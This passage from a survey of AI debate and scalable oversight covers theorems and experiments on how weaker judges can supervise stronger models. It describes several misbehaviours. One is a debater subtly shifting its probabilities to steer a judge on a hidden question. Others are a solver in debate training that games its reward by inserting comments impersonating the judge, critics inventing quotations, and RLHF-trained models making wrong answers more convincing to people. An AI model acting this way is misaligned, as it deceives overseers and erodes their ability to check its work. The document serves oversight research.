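| 66 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 4 | at least 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 hold, and all are necessary | 99 | at least 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the first row, the judge makes 191 judgements instead of 970,299. In the last row, checking every claim once would take her less work.

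This guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw from him. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and can't inspect how they reach their judgements. With ρ at 50 and three levels, being right 95% of the time requires at least 112,500 human answers, even if Bob is honest and the whole tree of claims is visible.

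Bob does little more than sample at random here, so the judge's own software could do his job. That brings the protocol close to the single-prover methods described earlier. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues is a special case of low sensitivity. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues fix the whole computation at the start, while Alice can split her claims as the debate proceeds. The theorem doesn't require an opponent who can find flaws, though such an opponent would catch many lies much sooner.

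It depends on a judge who never errs. If the judge is right 99% of the time and Alice must win all 191 debates, a true claim passes only about 15% of the time.

### Correct verdicts and steered judges

All these guarantees concern the verdict on the question the models debate. A judge may also form other beliefs while reading a debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how a debater can influence them. In its example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and one debater, Alice, can prove that it is. Many true arguments would win, and she chooses those that hint at neglected maintenance. The verdict is right, but the judge may also leave with a view about who is to blame.

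In Holland and colleagues' model, a debater's task is to win, but it also has a hidden aim of conveying something about a second question. It chooses among the strategies that win often enough. They apply this model to the 2023 protocol for noisy judgements, in which Alice reports a probability at every step and Bob objects only if it is too far from his own estimate. Alice can therefore shift all her probabilities slightly up if the answer to the second question is yes and slightly down if it is no.

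If the shifts are small enough, Alice's chance of winning provably changes by only about a percentage point. The information revealed about the hidden question grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the debate has revealed most of it. When K is 1, a shift of 0.04 percentage points is small enough. With that shift and a true probability of 50% at every step, a reader who knew Alice's method could guess the hidden answer correctly about 79% of the time after a million steps and more than 99% after ten million.

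The leak is slow only while Bob raises no objection, because the judge then sees just the outcome of each random draw. If he objects, she also sees Alice's exact figure for the disputed step. Alice calculates that figure by averaging a fixed number of samples and adding or subtracting the shift, so a reader who knows her method can usually work out the hidden answer from it at once. But an honest Bob will rarely object to shifts this small. The theorem is about how much information the transcript contains. It doesn't show that a person would notice the signal or change her mind, and a few well-chosen examples in plain language might influence her far more than millions of tiny shifts.

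As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also object to the average of Alice's deviations over a window of recent steps. A longer window lets him prove a smaller steady shift. For the shift of 0.04 points, their proof requires a window of at least 278 steps, and the judge needs fresh human judgements for every step. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who keeps shifting her figures in the same direction wins less than 1% of the time. If she shifted half her figures up and half down in a pattern her reader knew, the average would stay near zero and this check would probably miss the shifts.

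The earlier theorems still hold for whether the bridge is unsafe. Milgrom and Roberts' condition fails for the question of maintenance, because Bob's reward depends only on the verdict, so he gains nothing by correcting a false impression about anything else. The judge could hold a second debate about maintenance, with two models rewarded for arguing opposite sides, but only if she noticed that the first debate had given her an opinion on it.

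## Debate in experiments: when a critic helps a weaker judge

The guarantees for debate assume skilled debaters and judges who rarely make mistakes. Experiments since 2022 have instead used ordinary people and language models. Their results seem to conflict because the judges lacked information in some experiments and only skill in others. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything and lacked only skill, early experiments found little or no benefit, and recent ones suggest why.

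### Judges who could not read the source

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate, even with long texts. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some judges also saw short excerpts that writers had chosen to support a right answer and a wrong one. Others saw the same excerpts with a written argument for each answer. The excerpts raised accuracy, but the arguments added nothing. Judges already had the story and excerpts from its relevant parts, so the arguments had few facts left to supply. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments, which did not help either.

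In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, except for short excerpts that the debaters could reveal and the software marked as genuine. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge could question both sides and decided when to end the debate. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an answer chosen at random, which was wrong half the time.

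Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges also stated their confidence and received a logarithmic score, less a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average consultancy improved the judge's score by less than the penalty for its extra rounds. Confident mistakes were part of the reason. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always said "74%" would gain 0.17 bits per question, whereas judges in consultancies gained about 0.01 bits per round over an average of four rounds.

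Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the experts. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from GPT-4-Turbo by having it write sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. The debaters again had the story and a tool that verified their quotations.

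| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study of readers who had unlimited time.

This pattern fits the earlier result that a perfect reasoner can do no better with a debate than with the hidden text. Real judges could do better with a debate, because it also saves them the work of finding the relevant passage. The judges in these experiments did not, although the human judges came close. Khan and colleagues expect the method to depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story to fit the wrong answer, and the judge would again be comparing claims with no way to check them.

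### What the comparison with consultancy measures

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones. Assigning the consultant's answer at random also gives the judge the same 50% starting point as in a debate. But a model in ordinary use argues for the answer it would have chosen itself, which may be right much more than half the time.

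Suppose a model picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time, so a judge who always accepts its choice is also right 80% of the time. If researchers toss a coin to decide which answer the model argues for, the same judge is right only 50% of the time. A debate that leaves judges 76% accurate then appears to raise accuracy by 26 points, although they would do 4 points better by accepting the answer the model would have chosen itself.

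Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* identifies a problem with the consultancy result: the judge model believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 90% of answers and is right 54% of the time must accept 94% of the right answers and 86% of the wrong ones, so it has almost no defence against a persuasive consultant.

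The talk also describes a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a better-calibrated judge. Training raised a debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judges still became more accurate as debaters improved. No form of consultancy in the study significantly improved judges' accuracy in this way.

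A fairer baseline is open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer and defends it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right or wrong answer, so the judge's approval was no evidence that the answer was right. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

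### Judges who could see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of equal or lower ability as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images, the judge and debaters had the same material.

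Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate improved on the judge answering alone, but not as much as letting the judge read the article. On the other tasks, debate improved on the judge answering alone only a little or not at all. Changing the number of rounds or letting the judge reason first had little effect.

The information limits help explain this split. Quotations from a hidden article can help even a judge who only reads them. When nothing is hidden, any benefit must come from facts the model learned in training or from work the debate saves the judge. That saving can be large, as with the factors of 8,051, but only if the debaters offer arguments the judge can check and the judge checks them.

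When people know that a model is usually right, arguments that help them catch its errors may still not improve their accuracy overall. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. The arguments improved accuracy on questions the model had answered wrongly, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a one-point drop in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a three-point gain on the others.

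Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They concluded that people's own knowledge had probably contributed. A person can get this result without evaluating any of the model's arguments, by answering the questions she knows and deferring to the model on the rest.

### When the critic was better than the judge

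In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline, open consultancy, had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and software could check each answer.

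Macro-F1, the measure used for the judges, averages one score for recognising right answers with another for recognising wrong ones. If the engineer accepted every change, she would be right 80% of the time, but her macro-F1 would be only 44% because she would never identify a wrong change.

The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy. Its last three columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, according to a review of transcripts.

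| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, full debate | Checked, first critique only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% | 16% |
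| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Debate therefore helped three pairs and had no detectable effect on the other two. A simpler judge prompt reduced the first pair's gain to 7.3 points, mostly because the judge did better in consultancy. Counting that result, the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points.

The critic–judge gap was more useful than the generator–verifier gap for predicting which of the five pairs would benefit. The critic–judge gap is how well the critic classified answers minus how well the judge classified them with only the problem and the answer. It was close to zero in the two pairs that didn't benefit. In the other three, the critic was clearly better, and a judge who saw its criticism classified answers about as well as the critic did. The generator–verifier gap didn't separate the two groups because the stronger model was better at checking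 answers than at producing them in all five pairs.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and often just summarised the disagreement.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming task in which a critic helped the judge. The task was to build a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's code rejected a request as impossible only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge followed the sample cases through the code and accepted the code. The critic gave a short counterexample that proved the code wrong: a tree with three points has a total of at least 5, so a request for 3 is impossible, yet the code would not reject it. The judge confirmed this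 and changed its verdict.

In a failed case from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when n was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and rejected the objection.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that gained, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and that message agreed with judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. On the coding tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.

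Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. In these three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. If the engineer followed a judge's verdicts on her code, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of wrong changes accepted would be worth 0.06 per change to her.

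Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can't establish a general rule. Three pairs had both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, and the other two had neither, so the study can't separate their effects. The pairs that gained were also the most capable. In theory, a critic no better than the judge can still help if it makes different mistakes.

The critics in this study could also agree with the proposer, and nobody rewarded them for winning. The study was therefore closer to a test of an honest second opinion than of two models with opposed incentives.

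### People judging unfamiliar science

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested lay judges on scientific and technological claims, with about a hundred people in each condition. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

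Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy under consultancy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But with groups of this size, the final 57.6% isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing or the final 48.8% for consultancy. People gained less than in the experiments with hidden stories, possibly because the judges lacked facts and debaters had no tool for showing them verified quotations.

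Combining several judges' answers after the debate worked better. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted votes by confidence. Further discussion among the judges added nothing, so the gain came from combining their separate judgements.

The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing, which shows that a debate can lead a weak judge to wrong answers on questions it would otherwise get right. All three models started with far more right answers than the people did, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are generally better judges of a debate.

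### Training a model against its critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have tested it on models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a less capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solver. Neither reward used the correct answers.

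In the baseline, the judge approved more and more solutions, but the solutions' accuracy eventually fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. The solver began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them.

With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer during training, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The stable accuracy probably matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

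The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words largely prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so late in training, because objecting brought more reward. Once a critic objects to nearly everything, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that it objected, and only an objection she can check is useful.

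The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. A rebuttal from the solver then helped, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge. Critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations and errors.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same problem without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then simulated training by selecting the texts that would win most often before a weaker judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented the drop in accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean.

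The two studies reached different results on whether the critic needs to improve along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than none. The difference may come from how strongly each method optimizes solutions against the judge. Choosing the best of ten solutions can reveal weaknesses in the judge, but a model in long training can learn tricks that work on every question, and a fixed critic can't learn to expose them. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from stronger critiques.

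### As the gap in ability widens

Debate may help a judge less as models become stronger. Joshua Engels and others tested this in 2025 with four games: debate, the social game Mafia, a task about backdoors in code, and war games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in every game as the gap widened.

Engels and others measured the gap in Elo ratings, a chess system that converts a difference in skill into a chance of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. Suppose debate gives the judge an advantage worth 400 points. She would then succeed half the time in overseeing a model rated 400 points above her, but only about 9% of the time with a model rated 800 points above her.

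They also studied nested oversight, in which a weak system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. If the judge in this illustration splits the 400-point gap into two equal steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time. If failures are independent, both steps succeed 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one large step. With four steps, the figure falls to 52%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If debate gave her no advantage, splitting the gap in two would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

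Some experiments found the opposite trend over a narrower range. Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on several tasks. Both debaters improved together, so the one defending the right answer also became more convincing. That advantage could disappear if the arguments became too complex for the judge to follow. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would then be unsure instead of confidently wrong, but their judges were overconfident when they felt most certain.

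## How explanations can make a judge less accurate

Free information never lowers a perfect reasoner's expected payoff, because she can always ignore it. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. But the proof assumes that she knows how often each kind of explanation accompanies right and wrong answers, and that she weighs what she reads correctly. A real judge can fail to do either, and can then end up worse off than if she had read no explanation.

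### Two ways to lose from free information

In the original example, where 80% of changes are right, the engineer expects 0.54 by accepting only those with clear explanations: 90% of the right changes and 30% of the wrong ones. Suppose a new version of the model makes every wrong change look clear and she doesn't notice. She still accepts 90% of right changes, but now she accepts every wrong one too, so she expects

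0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 0.12.

Without explanations she would accept every change and expect 0.20. She expects less with them only because she rejects some changes, all of which are right, since only right changes still look unclear. A perfect reasoner with the same explanations would ignore them and also expect 0.20.

She misjudges how explanations relate to correctness. When a change looks clear, she thinks it has a 92% chance of being right, but the true chance is 78%. The judges in cheap-talk theory avoid this mistake because they know how the model's incentives shape what it writes.

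Biased weighing is a separate problem, which better statistics about the model wouldn't fix. Suppose she knows all the rates, but after reading the model's case for its code, she gives too little weight to the faults she finds herself. In an earlier example, she accepted 85% of right changes and 55% of wrong ones unaided, which gave her 0.35. If the explanation leads her to accept 95% and 85% instead, she gets 0.25, because the loss from accepting more wrong changes is larger than the gain from accepting more right ones.

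### Convincing explanations of false claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which read ten Wikipedia passages before answering and reached the right verdict on 78% of claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims GPT-3.5 got right and the claims it got wrong.

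| What people saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, but a perfect reasoner could show the same pattern. Someone who knew only that 78% of the model's verdicts were right should have followed all of them. She would have been right 78% of the time overall, but wrong every time the model was wrong. The participants who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, so they would have scored better by trusting the model more. To show that explanations harm judges, an experiment has to measure a loss of accuracy over all the cases, or over cases where the judge had reason to be suspicious.

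People who read the passages were about as accurate overall, at 73%, as people who read the explanations, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. People were more accurate with the explanations than with the passages as long as fewer than about 30% of the explanations were wrong.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. A more capable model may contradict itself less often, so these results from 2023 are weak evidence of how often people would catch a current model's errors.

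### When research strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues looked for bias more directly in their main experiment. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of two possible answers, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

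After the research, people were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Research can mislead a perfect reasoner about a particular question, but over many wrong answers it should lower her confidence on average. The participants still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since the odds they gave the model's answer grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

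Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model. One concluded from this that its answer was certain. That reasoning could reflect a bias towards the model, or a mistaken belief that 20 minutes of searching would have uncovered any error. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. The model also got only twelve questions wrong, so a few misleading web pages could have had a large effect.

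Half of the participants also received a list of six points to research, which the model wrote to help them check its answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 74% for the others (p = 0.19). The list lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in the first wave of the experiment (p = 0.027), but not in the second, when people earned $15 for each correct answer. On questions the model had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

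A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without help from AI. According to Recchia and colleagues, they averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the model's answer. But their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the answer without the list. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%.

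The ten were not a random sample, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that seeing the model's answer moves people's accuracy towards the model's, making weak researchers more accurate and strong ones less accurate. Seeing the answer also makes their verdicts less useful for supervision, because if a judge nearly always agrees with the model, their approval is almost no help in identifying wrong answers.

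### Training on human approval

Training can produce the change that misled the engineer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to resemble human ratings. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program.

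Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. A rise of that size would leave the engineer worse off by 0.11 per change if she accepted as many right changes as before. The trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and their programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that people had time to write.

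*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the program that assigned rewards was not given the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people.

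The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten training texts and that people with little time can't check long articles either. The second point has some force, because a reward based on what people can check may barely depend on correctness for the hardest questions. But the model might still know the right answer when the reward doesn't depend on it. Neither side tested this combination, since the original training withheld the story from both the model and the reward program, and the corrected training gave it to both.

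The experiment with people therefore shows that training against a reward based on poor information can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how often ordinary training does so. More recent evidence, including the reward hacking in the debate-training experiment described earlier, supports the general mechanism. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models specifically to persuade and found that even small ones became much more persuasive.

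### Experiments with newer models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and most also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often than predictions alone did (p = 0.03), but no style significantly changed people's accuracy. Much of the extra reliance seemed to be on wrong predictions. GPT-4o wrote its explanations from the same table of facts that people could see, so the explanations could have helped only by saving people work.

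In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw the answer alone accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. With an explanation that argued for the answer, they accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. With the model's full written reasoning, they accepted 75% and 54%.

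People also judged poorly which explanations had helped them. When they rated the written reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and were right 56% of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time.

Some explanations from current models do help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of them. People who saw the model's explanations chose the correct answer on 89% of the questions it got right, up from 62.5% with its answers alone, and on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, up from 27.5%. Their overall accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, higher than the model's 60%.

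On visual puzzles, by contrast, explanations from another model made people more confident but no more accurate. A likely reason for the difference is that people can check a written argument against a written logic question line by line, which is much harder with a pattern of shapes. But the logic study by Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, and the two tasks also used different models.

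### What the remedies gain and lose

Replacing a one-sided explanation with arguments for both sides, or with the evidence itself, can reduce over-reliance. The table compares both replacements with a one-sided explanation. Its last two columns show more than what share of the AI's answers must be wrong for the replacement to be better, first if all errors are equally bad and then if accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it is for the engineer.

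| Replacement and experiment | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Better above, equal costs | Better above, engineer's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, Si and colleagues | 65% → 44% | 13% → 27% | 40% | 18% |
| Passages, Si and colleagues | 65% → 46% | 13% → 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Both sides, Palod and colleagues | 58% → 47% | 26% → 32% | 36% | 16% |

All three replacements made people miss fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, none would raise accuracy, but all would raise the engineer's payoff if these rates carried over to her work. With 25 people in each group, the changes Palod and colleagues found could be due to chance.

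In the earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers helped only when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because they trusted the model less when it was right.

Supplying evidence helps only if people read it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the passages were already on the screen, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people open the sources when an AI system only links to them.

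Deciding before seeing the advice should protect a judge from adopting the model's view too early. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and others found that a set of designs meant to make people think first, including this one, reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. The protection is only partial, though. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave an estimate before seeing the model's answer, but research still made them more confident in the model's errors.

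Deciding first may also lead people to reject good advice. In one of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. On their own, they were right 37% of the time. After seeing the AI's answer, they were right 50% of the time, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much of this resistance came from deciding first.

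Feedback on cases with known answers can correct the engineer's wrong belief about clear explanations. She expects about 8% of the changes she accepts to be wrong, but the true share is 22% after the model changes. If she checked 50 accepted changes, she would expect to find four faults but would typically find eleven. She should also test some of the changes she rejects, because otherwise she would never learn that all of them were right.

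It is less clear that feedback corrects biased weighing. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still increased their reliance on the AI without making them more accurate. But every group received this feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have done without it. Each person also saw only about five to seven wrong predictions in the 20 scored decisions, which gave them very little chance to learn what a wrong explanation looks like.
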